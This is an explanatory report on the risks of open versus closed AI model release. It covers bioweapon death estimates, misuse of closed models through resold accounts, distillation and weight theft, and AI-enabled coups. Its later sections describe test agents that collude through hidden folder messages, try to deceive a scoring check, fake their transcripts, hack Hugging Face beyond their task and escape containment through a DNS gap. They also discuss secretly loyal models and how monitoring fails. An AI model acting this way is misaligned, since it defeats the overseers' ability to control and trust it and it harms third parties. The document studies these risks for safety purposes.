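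Hardware costs limit how many people can run a downloaded model, but not reliably. Saxe expects smaller, compressed versions of GLM-5.2 to need fewer chips. A criminal who buys one server can also sell unfiltered access to hundreds of people who couldn't afford their own. The cost may also do little to exclude the most dangerous users, since a group planning an attack for two years can save up.

**Independence** between holders is the least realistic assumption. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model's advice is good enough for an attack to work at all. If it is, each holder has a two in ten million chance of causing a disaster each year, and otherwise the chance is zero. The expected number of disasters is still one a year, but the chance of at least one falls from 63% to 43%. Shared causes like this make a year without disasters more likely, but they also raise the average number of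 disasters in the remaining years, here from 1.6 to 2.3.

Greenblatt feared that a few widely reported attacks could inspire imitators, as mass shootings have done in the United States. A first attack could instead lead to fewer attacks if it frightened governments into acting, which Alexander expects to happen while the damage is still small.

A closed model can have ten million customers too, and some of them will be dangerous. Its developer can lower p for all of them by improving a filter, and can lower N by closing accounts. These measures need only keep N × p small. After an open release, the developer can't change either number, so preventing harm depends on outside barriers such as the checks on DNA orders.

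### Whether the most careless person sets the pace

People who have the weights can also cause a disaster without meaning to. When OpenAI started in December 2015, its founders planned to make its work available to everyone. Alexander (2015) objected in *Should AI Be Open?* that they worried too much about who would use a powerful AI and too little about whether anyone could control it.

He described a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until sure it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first. Testing takes time, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. People had hoped the race would be unfair because the best researchers would join Dr. Good. But if Dr. Good publishes each advance while still testing it, Dr. Amoral can download the work and switch it on. Someone will always be willing to skip the tests, so openness lets the most careless person in the world decide how fast AI research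 goes.

Alexander said that this argument needs two assumptions. One is a hard takeoff, in which AI goes very quickly from below human ability to far above it. His evidence was that evolution took tens of millions of years to get from cow-like animals to early humans, but humans took only tens of thousands to get from spears to nuclear weapons. If progress is slow, many people will have AIs of similar strength, and there will be time to notice and correct mistakes.

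The danger also depends on whether powerful AI is hard to control. Alexander pointed out that Google Maps had a simple task and years of refinement, yet still occasionally gave drivers dangerous directions. Google can repair its maps, but a system more capable than its makers might resist repair. If control is easy, a careless person can do only limited damage, and openness prevents one company or government from gaining too much power by being the only one with AI. Alexander thought this benefit too small to justify a risk of extinction.

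In a closing note to his 2026 essay, Alexander gave up a third assumption, which he had not listed in 2015. He and other critics had imagined AI as an algorithm that could leak, so that anyone who had it could become a leading developer. They had not foreseen how much would depend on computing power. He writes that today's downloaders "can use it but not improve upon it", which he finds less frightening. He now describes himself as neutral on open weights.

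The revision is right about most holders of the weights, who can't afford the next large step in general ability. But fine-tuning is also a kind of improvement, and OpenAI used it to make gpt-oss better at biology. The careless person of 2015 would have to be a careless company or government in 2026, and there are perhaps dozens of those rather than millions. They do gain from other developers' releases, because they can start from a strong model and study its design.

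The revision also concerns only the pace of progress. If a published model is already hard to control, things can go wrong without anyone improving it, because any of its ten million holders could run it with too much access and too little supervision. Alexander's assumption about control therefore still matters, even if his worry about who sets the pace now applies to far fewer people.

### An estimate of deaths from biological attacks

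The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) notes that developers and government institutes now treat a major AI-assisted terrorist attack as a credible concern. Few people have tried to estimate how many deaths to expect. Greenblatt did so in 2025, after Anthropic said it could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological, chemical or similar weapons. He asked what would happen if models that did have this ability were released with open weights.

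He estimated that such open models would cause about 100,000 additional deaths a year on average, compared with a world that had none and where closed models had good safeguards. Almost all of these deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he took to have killed about 30 million people. He thought open models would raise the chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1% a year.

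These numbers don't quite fit together, because a 0.1% annual chance of 30 million deaths averages 30,000 deaths a year. An average of 100,000 requires a chance of about 0.33%, or one extra pandemic every 300 years, which is a generous reading of "somewhat more". But Greenblatt also expected some pandemics to be far worse than COVID-19, and a 0.1% chance would be enough if the average toll were 100 million. He stressed that the estimate was very uncertain and depended heavily on the number of reasonably competent bioterrorists. If 1,000 people tried each year, a total chance of 0.33% would mean that each had about a 1 in 300,000 chance of succeeding.

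One of his readers compared the estimate with deaths from past epidemics and pandemics, which averaged 2.4 million a year between 1900 and 2023 when scaled to today's population. Another 100,000 a year would increase this natural risk by only about 4%, but that would still be as many deaths every year as in a large war.

Greenblatt thought that the ordinary benefits of these releases would not justify such a toll. Even so, he thought the releases might save lives overall, because he was more worried about AI takeover. He put the chance of takeover at roughly 30%, and expected takeover and other causes to kill about 20% of humanity on average. Open models let researchers outside the large companies retrain a model freely and study its inner workings, which could help make later systems safer. They also show the public how capable AI has become.

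With such high stakes, a tiny improvement is enough. In a world of 8.2 billion people, lowering the chance that everyone dies by 0.0012 percentage points saves 100,000 lives on average. But raising it by the same amount causes another 100,000 deaths on average, and Greenblatt acknowledged that open models could also speed up dangerous research. Nobody can measure effects that small, so whether the release does good on balance depends on a judgement about which effect is larger, and the deaths it would cause are easier to foresee. Greenblatt did not recommend publishing such models, and he noted that the benefits would be much smaller if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to their closed models.

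#### A trial with novices

The estimate applies only to models that help amateurs, and early evidence that models do this was weaker than many had expected. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. One group could use mid-2025 AI models and the internet, while the other had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the other group, a difference of about one person.

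So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. When Hong and colleagues pooled the individual tasks, they estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. The result still shows how misleading written tests can be. OpenAI's retrained gpt-oss had beaten human experts on such tests, yet novices using models from the same period got little measurable help in the lab.

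The trial is a reason to think that models had not clearly reached Greenblatt's threshold by mid-2025. It is weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, which are much more capable. It also measured ordinary novices, while the danger comes from the rare person or group with more training, money and patience. A model that doesn't help the average novice could still enable such a person or group to succeed.

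#### Where the balance would change

Greenblatt expected his view to reverse for more capable models. He thought open release would probably be harmful once models could speed up AI research substantially, perhaps making progress in algorithms 1.5 times as fast, or could copy themselves and survive without human help. He thought the same, with somewhat less confidence, of models that could greatly speed up the development of biological weapons. Open models this capable would add to the larger risks he had hoped open release would reduce.

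The evidence on whether open models have these abilities yet is indirect. In October 2026, Anthropic warned that models might soon spread from device to device, including household appliances, without needing a data centre, so presumably they could not yet do this reliably. For the other abilities, the best clue is how quickly open models follow closed ones. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that the open model GLM-5.2 was 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. If the gap is similar in AI research, an open model will pass Greenblatt's mark within about half a year of the first closed one.

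Biological weapons may be the closest case, because Anthropic has doubts about whether Claude Opus 4.6 could help a state weapons programme. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 about equal to that model in cybersecurity. That doesn't show the two are equal in biology, but SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models in biology too, and Z.ai has since published a stronger successor. Open models may therefore already have reached the level at which Greenblatt would consider their release harmful.

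## How outsiders gain access to closed models

Closed release protects the public only if it keeps dangerous people away from the model. Outsiders can gain access in four main ways: using accounts under false names or buying access from someone who does, going through one of the developer's partners or contractors, training their own model on the closed model's answers, or stealing the weights. The table shows how much control the developer keeps in each case.

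| Route | What the outsider gets | Can the developer notice? | Can the developer end it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary or resold account | Use of the model, with its safeguards | Usually, but often late | Yes, by banning accounts |
| Partner or contractor | Use of a model that the public can't have | Less easily, because the requests seem to come from a trusted organisation | Yes |
| Training on the model's answers | A different model with some of the same abilities | Yes, if it happens on a large scale | It can stop further copying, but can't take back what was copied |
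| Theft of the weights | The model itself | Perhaps never | No |

### Ordinary and resold accounts

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that spies had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it called GTG-1002. According to Palo Alto Networks' *The Dawn of the Autonomous Agent*, Claude looked for weak points, exploited them, moved through the victims' networks and analysed what it found. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the work. The company had noticed the activity in mid-September and spent ten days working out its extent, banning accounts as it identified them.

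Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, finds that this method had spread to every type of attacker the company investigated. In one case, a Russian-speaking operator, probably working for the state, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. AI agents checked whether security products had detected the operator's malware and, if so, rewrote it until it evaded them.

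In another case, criminals stole an API key from one of their victims. An API key is a credential that lets a program use a paid model, and the criminals used this one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Their requests would at first have seemed to the developer to come from a legitimate customer.

Anthropic says it stopped the activity in every case it describes, but a ban can't undo an attack that has already succeeded. The Russian-speaking operator had taken more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency before Anthropic stopped it.

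Some misuse is also hard to recognise from any one conversation. The operators of a network of fake dating apps had Claude play invented people, and these personas sent about 2.4 million messages in two weeks. Each exchange looked like ordinary role-play, and nothing in it showed that the person on the other end was paying for messages and believed the match was real. To catch this, a developer has to look for patterns across many conversations, which is harder if it has promised customers not to keep their data. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* that in September Anthropic introduced a system for businesses that combines automated monitoring for misuse with a promise to retain no data. Such a system presumably has to catch misuse as it happens, because investigators can't review the conversations later.

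Many attackers buy access from resellers instead of opening their own accounts. The resellers create thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards. They also serve people in countries where Anthropic doesn't sell its models, such as China and Russia. When Anthropic bans one account, a reseller can move its customers to another. Anthropic therefore tries to trace groups of accounts back to the organisation behind them, and it can demand proof of identity when it sees signs of resale. Attackers who use resellers also take a risk, because some resellers save their customers' conversations and sell them.

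Some people have used Claude without knowing it. According to Anthropic, Moonshot AI secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and displayed the answers as if they came from its own model, Kimi. One of those customers, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage of a single person. Anthropic says DeepSeek did something similar, and that the requests it forwarded included some from a person working with data from a Russian defence agency. Anthropic could see all of this, but Claude had been answering the requests in the meantime.

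#### What attackers use in practice

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks carried out with AI. Attackers were using programs that direct an AI model through a whole attack. Security teams had originally built these programs to test their own defences. The NCSC said the attacks had become fast and cheap because attackers could combine the programs with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

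The agency did not say how many attackers used each, but in the attacks it was seeing, the two seem to be interchangeable. The attackers exploited only known weaknesses, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of the incidents. Exploiting such weaknesses doesn't require one of the best models. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike as saying that many groups did well enough with older open models such as DeepSeek's. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker gave only rudimentary instructions, and the AI agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes.

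If closed developers shut out every reseller, these attackers could switch to open models. Closed release can therefore do little about attacks that need only the abilities open models already have. It matters more for newer abilities, where Anthropic's record is better. All the malicious hacking in its September report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the company found none on the more capable Fable or Mythos. However, Fable was available for only part of the period, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it detected.

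### Access through a partner or contractor

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and reserved for trusted defenders, was supposed to be much harder to reach. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), the company gave access to 11 named partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to about 40 other organisations.

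Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day it was announced. Bloomberg's source, a person familiar with the matter, supplied screenshots and a live demonstration. One member of the group reportedly worked for an Anthropic contractor and had credentials. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the group then guessed the model's location with the help of information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The source told Bloomberg that the group had not used the model for hacking (see also SiliconANGLE, 2026).

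Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's systems, and that it had no evidence of any effect beyond that vendor. VKTR noted that Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in, what it had done with the model or whether it still had access. The wording of Anthropic's statement suggests that it may have learned of the group from journalists, in which case it had gone two weeks without noticing outsiders using its most restricted model.

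David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the partner organisations probably had access. The formula for many holders shows why this is plausible. If 3,000 people have access and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of letting an outsider in, through malice or carelessness, the chance that at least one does so within a year is 26%. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance, it is 95%.

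Lindner also inferred that China must already have had access, since even a group from an online forum had managed to get it. This is a guess, but a reasonable one, because a foreign intelligence service would have had far more resources than the forum group and much more reason to stay quiet.

While such access lasts, it can be nearly as useful to an attacker as an open model, especially if the developer has relaxed the safeguards for its partners. But the model still runs on machines that the developer or its partners control. The forum group could not retrain Mythos Preview or share copies of it, and Anthropic could lock the group out once it found the account or connection they were using.

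### Training on a model's answers

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. An outsider can distill someone else's model by sending it a very large number of tasks, recording its answers and, where possible, its reasoning, and training a new model to reproduce them. The outsider then has a model with its own weights and some of the closed model's abilities.

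In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, as Fortune (2026) reported. Reuters (2026) saw a letter to US senators dated 10 June in which Anthropic said that operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had run a larger campaign, involving 28.8 million exchanges and almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

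By September, Anthropic's numbers were much higher. The periods differ in length, so the last column of the table gives each total as a daily average.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges Anthropic attributed to it | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | More than 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | More than 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | More than 23 million | 250,000 |
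| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | More than 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | More than 400,000 | 20,000 |

The two figures for Alibaba show how hard such a campaign is to stop. The June letter counted 28.8 million exchanges, so more than 120 million of those in the later total were not in it. Either Alibaba collected most of its data after Anthropic discovered the campaign, or Anthropic at first saw only a small part of the campaign. Anthropic says that when it banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its requests to a second pool.

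Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters, and The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reports no comment from the company. Alibaba also did not answer the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, whose article *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, an expert who disputed the accusation. Tian called it an attempt to hold back Chinese competitors and said that distillation is common throughout the industry. He used to head a research institute at SenseTime, a Chinese company that Anthropic later accused of training on Claude conversations bought from resellers.

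China's Ministry of Commerce answered similar accusations about Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). The ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries.

The figures come from Anthropic, which competes with these companies and wants the US government to act against them. In September, the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI sided with Anthropic, accusing Alibaba, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun of copying American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), describes distillation as the core of these companies' strategy.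 The agencies' support makes the accusation more credible, though they may have relied partly on the American companies' own data.

#### What the copy can do

A distilled model does not inherit the original's safeguards. Anthropic reports from its own experiments that training a model on another model's answers can bring it closer to dangerous abilities in biology or hacking, even when the answers contain little about either subject. It explains that the new model learns to reason better in general and can apply this to any field. A filter that blocks questions about viruses would therefore not fully prevent outsiders from copying abilities useful for working with viruses.

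A distilled model usually remains weaker than the original. Anthropic (2026) argued in a July statement on open models that distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones but can't make them equal or better. Still, most of the accused companies publish weights. If one of them trains a model on Claude's answers and publishes its weights, anyone can download some of the abilities that Anthropic meant to restrict.

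Strong safeguards make copying harder. Anthropic says that before the release of GLM-5.3, Z.ai tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities and gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Z.ai employees then turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, which they considered less well protected. The other company's model supplied most of what they copied, while Opus 4.6 mainly graded the answers. So if a rival offers a similar model with weaker safeguards, one developer's safeguards may only redirect the copying.

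The law has done little to prevent this access. US export controls restrict chips and the transfer of software, but Kevin Wolf, a former official who administered them, told Fortune (2026) that asking a model questions over the internet does not count as exporting it.

### Theft of the weights

If someone steals a closed model's weights, the developer has no more control over the stolen copy than it would over a copy downloaded from an open release.

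Thieves can copy a model's weights over a network despite the size of the files. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, and criminals described in Anthropic's September report stole more than a terabyte from a single technology company. A connection of one gigabit per second can transfer Kimi K3's weights in about three hours. If a developer limits the data leaving the machines that store its weights to ten megabits per second, the same transfer takes 13 days, which gives its security staff much more time to notice.

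A developer that shares its weights also depends on the recipients to keep them private. In February 2023, Meta began sending the weights of its first LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted the weights online, where anyone could download them. Anthropic's partners could use Mythos Preview but did not receive its weights, so a careless partner could not leak them.

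#### RAND's security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, defines five levels of security by the attackers each should stop. The first should stop an amateur with a few days and $1,000, and the second a professional hacker with several weeks and $10,000. The third should stop disloyal employees, as well as a team of about ten experienced people, such as a criminal gang, with several months and $1 million. The fourth should stop most operations by a capable state, which might commit a hundred people and $10 million for a year. The fifth should stop a leading cyber power that makes the theft a top priority and is willing to spend several years and up to $1 billion on it. Nevo and colleagues thought that reaching the fifth level would take years and probably require help from national security agencies.

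Companies have openly acknowledged that their security falls short of the top levels on RAND's scale. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it strengthened its security, partly by limiting how fast data could leave the systems holding the model's weights. It said the new measures should stop most criminals and other non-state attackers, but it did not claim they would withstand a sophisticated state targeting the company. This is roughly the third level on RAND's scale. A state racing to build AI has an obvious reason to steal a leading model's weights.

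Attackers have become stronger since then. RAND defined its levels by how many people and how much money an attacker had, but AI now lets small teams do more. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes individuals and small groups who ran campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. If one person with AI agents can now do the work of ten professionals, security designed in 2024 to stop a lone hacker may have to withstand an attack that would have taken a team back then. Defenders have AI agents too, but a company that was at the third level in 2025 would need better security today to stay at that level.

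### How a secret theft differs from publication

Publishing a model gives it to millions of people, most of them harmless. Thieves are few, but they have already committed a serious crime to get the model and probably have a purpose in mind. If they could break into a leading AI company, they can probably also get the hardware to run the model. As the calculation with ten million holders showed, a handful of dangerous holders can account for nearly all of the risk, so a theft may be much more dangerous than the small number of thieves suggests.

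Theft of a closed model can still be less dangerous than publication. A state that steals a model for its intelligence service has good reasons not to share it with criminals or terrorists, who might use it against that state. The stolen copy would then not help a lone fanatic who wants to start an epidemic. However, criminals who steal a model might sell it, and if anyone posts the weights online, the theft becomes an open release.

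Secret theft of a model also leaves the public without warning. After Z.ai published GLM-5.3, several organisations tested it within weeks and told the public what it could do. If someone steals a closed model, its developer knows what the model can do but may not know that an enemy has it. In that case, banks and hospitals would see no reason to fix their systems faster, and governments might blame a series of strange attacks on the wrong country.

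A thief can also keep its use of the model secret. In its July statement, Anthropic wrote that the most dangerous model may be one that a government trains in secret and gives only to its military and security services. A government could use a stolen model the same way without paying to train it.

The possibility of theft also changes the invented example over 20 years. In that example, five years of restriction reduced the total risk from 11.0% to 3.9%, because a defence arrived before the public got the model. The calculation ignored theft. Suppose instead that someone steals the weights after two years and that this doubles the yearly risk, from 0.5% to 1%, until the defence arrives at the end of year five. The total risk over 20 years is then

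1 − (0.995^2 × 0.99^3 × 0.999^15) = 5.4%

If the thief is as dangerous as everyone who would have downloaded an open release combined, the yearly risk rises to 2% and the total to 8.2%. Closed release still does better than open release, but it loses more than half its advantage.

The longer a developer keeps a valuable model closed, the more time thieves have to take it. If the chance of theft is 10% a year, it is about 5% over six months and 41% over five years. In the example, closed release had a large benefit only when the restriction lasted for years, so a developer that wants this benefit has to keep determined thieves out for years.

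## When the developer or a government is the dangerous actor

Even if a developer prevents all theft of its model's weights, the people who already have them can cause a disaster, through carelessness or on purpose. So can a government with authority over those people.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, without being told to. OpenAI let three outside investigators spend six days on its premises, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, had earlier estimated how many deaths open models might cause.

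The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a specific flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to break in and fetch a "flag", a piece of text that proves it succeeded. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox with no intended way to contact the others. An estimated 30 to 40% of the tasks were impossible because the flaw did not allow a break-in. Agents given these tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

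All the agents installed software from the same internal store, Artifactory, where they could see what others were fetching and create folders that others could see. On 8 July, one agent began leaving messages in folder names. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. They held back because they expected the scoring program to check the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. They spent days trying to get past this check by deception, but OpenAI had not set one up, so the simple cheat would have worked.

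Some of the agents hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face, which might show how the scoring worked. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet. Early the next day, it found that uploading a malicious dataset made the site's server return unrelated data, and by the afternoon another agent could run its own commands on the servers. About 700 agents took part in the attack, including more than 90% of the 533 already active on the board. In their written reasoning, agents noted that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined to help the others. At least one refused. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

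About 95% of the attackers were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. OpenAI's customers used Sol with filters that detect hacking, but OpenAI had switched them off in its own test to measure the model's full ability. METR thinks the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

OpenAI acted irresponsibly here, because its test put Hugging Face at risk. There had been earlier signs of trouble. According to OpenAI, agents had used improvised message boards in training since May, and a model first gained administrator rights over Artifactory on 26 June. METR did not examine how much of this OpenAI had noticed, because OpenAI's safeguards were outside the agreed scope.

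### OpenAI's pauses and new containment

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then stopped running its leading models in research wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, and afterward decided case by case what could resume. The company also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold.

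OpenAI used to monitor mainly the work it considered riskiest. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or an evaluation. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to AI investigators. If the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring takes roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors, which might tempt a company in a close race to monitor less.

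The new system soon failed. On 20 September, a research model in a restricted environment found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates web addresses into numerical ones. It used the gap to ask an outside chatbot for help with a research question. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown did not work, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

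OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again, until 1 October. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company expected to need more pauses as AI develops. Other developers have had accidents too. According to TechSpot, Anthropic's agents escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations.

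OpenAI then moved its frontier training offline. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes a large test in which the company's strongest models tried to escape the new environment. The models found ways to break out of hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes and communicate between isolated tasks. The company can fix the flaws it finds, but a stronger model may find others. By November, a central system could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

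#### What the release choice could have changed

Since nearly all the attackers were copies of an unreleased model, neither open nor closed release would have prevented the attack. A developer that plans to publish its weights still has to train and test the model first, and it can make the same mistakes. Proposals that focus on release also leave a gap before it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments build up public institutions that can evaluate models before deployment, but that evaluation could easily come after an accident like this one.

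OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* comes closer to addressing this problem. It argues that a developer should have to document why a run is safe before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning. OpenAI acknowledges that these arguments will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

Whether the model was open or closed would have mattered more after the attack. OpenAI told METR that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model. If the weights had already been public, other people could have kept running it. But few people who download a model can afford to run tens of thousands of agents at once, so the largest accidents are likely to start inside the leading companies. Smaller ones could start anywhere, with nobody monitoring them. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning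 shot" and thought it might be the last.

### How a small group could seize power with AI

A president who wants to stay in office after losing an election needs soldiers to control the streets, officials to issue orders and technicians to keep the power on. If enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could remove the need for their cooperation once it surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. Forethought, the institute that published the report, names leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters in a summary also titled *AI-enabled coups*, and warns that such a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

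The calculation used earlier for many holders also shows why large conspiracies are likely to be exposed. Suppose 1,000 people have to know about a plot and each independently has a 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one of them exposes it is 1 − 0.99^1000, or 99.996%. If AI carries out most of the tasks and only ten people have to know, the chance falls to 9.6%.

#### AI workers in place of people who might refuse

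Davidson and colleagues fear that leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only those leaders. This would most obviously help a head of state, who could present each replacement as a way to save money or keep up with a foreign army. By the time of a coup, the people who could have refused to take part would no longer be in their jobs.

The Hugging Face attack is some evidence that AI can supply the organisation a coup needs. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, which passed parts of the work on. Other agents acted as recruiters, pressing agents to risk failing their own tasks for the group. But this was all computer work, and holding a capital city takes physical force. An army would need reliable robots or drones before it could do without most of its soldiers. Plotters may not need the whole army, though. Davidson and colleagues note that coups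 have succeeded with a few battalions when the other forces stayed out.

The argument also depends on the AI obeying. A developer could train it to refuse illegal orders, and copies of a model that had learned this well would all tend to refuse. They would also tend to fail together, because they share the same weights. A thousand copies ordered to fire on a crowd may come close to making a single decision, whereas soldiers would each decide separately. At Hugging Face, recognising that the attack was wrong did not stop most of the agents from joining it.

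Those agents weren't following OpenAI's wishes either, which should worry anyone plotting a coup with AI. If leaders replace their guards with AI and it stops obeying, they have no people left to restrain it. An attempted coup could therefore end in loss of control, with the AI holding power instead of the plotters.

#### Hidden loyalties

An insider might instead make a model secretly loyal to one person, for instance by adding training examples that teach it to serve that person in rare situations and behave normally otherwise. If the army and several ministries then adopted the model, they would all depend on a system that served someone else. A model that helps build its successor could also pass the loyalty on.

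The plotter would have to hide this from the colleagues who work on the training data and test the model, which is difficult in a company with hundreds of researchers. Hiding it becomes easier as AI takes over more of that work, because fewer people see how a model is made.

Such a loyalty could also be hard to find afterwards. At Hugging Face, the agents learned to fake part of their transcripts by making one command appear while a different one ran. METR found this in about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases it found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. These agents were trying to fool a scoring program and had no secret loyalty. Still, they developed their methods in a few days, and a model trained to hide its actions might do better.

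#### Exclusive access to the strongest systems

A small group could also gain power if only its members had access to the strongest AI. Davidson and colleagues distinguish two ways this could happen. One AI project could pull far ahead of the others, or a few people inside a project could keep its best system for themselves.

No project currently seems to be far enough ahead. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have leading closed models. But a lead of a few months could become much larger if AI greatly accelerated AI research. A company that made three years of ordinary progress in six months would be far ahead of a rival that had started six months behind.

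Developers already have exclusive access to new models for short periods, because they use them internally before release. In July, OpenAI reported on a model in internal use whose actions included trying to connect to other employees' machines without a good reason. Companies can restrict access further for security reasons. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's researchers could no longer use the model responsible. That was sensible, but a leader with worse motives could also cite security to deny colleagues access to a powerful system.

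### Protections against insiders

Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to set and enforce rules against misuse, audit their models for secret loyalties, and share their best systems with several groups. They want governments to adopt principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical purposes from more than one supplier.

Rules and oversight are weakest against the people at the top. A chief executive can rewrite a company's rules or dismiss the person who enforces them. A government inspector can restrain the chief executive, but the inspector may work for a head of state who is planning a coup. Oversight therefore has to involve bodies that don't answer to the same leader, such as a legislature, a court or a board that the chief executive cannot remove. Someone outside the leadership also needs to see the logs of how the leadership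 uses the model.

The investigation at OpenAI is a useful test of outside audits. OpenAI cooperated by providing about 1,300 transcripts, inviting the investigators back twice and giving them computing credits, of which they used roughly $400,000 worth. But it fixed the dates they could investigate, limited them to seven questions and kept the right to remove non-public information from their report. The investigators also could not run the main model themselves. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions beyond what the report notes. The investigators acknowledge that, while drafting the report, they considered whether they might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, but they stand by their findings.

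The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to have copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, read most of them. Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and had described the change as something harmless. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. An auditor looking for a hidden loyalty would face a worse version of this problem, because the AI doing the reading might share the loyalty. Using a different company's model would help.

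METR also wants investigators to trace bad behaviour to its causes in training. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. METR at least knew something had gone wrong, whereas an audit for hidden loyalties may have to search for behaviour that has never appeared.

With wider access, a plotter would face opponents with equally good tools. Parliament, the courts and rival government departments could use the same system to look for hacked equipment or check suspicious orders. They would need the company's strongest internal model, because last year's public version would be of limited use. But every additional user makes a leak more likely, as the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview showed.

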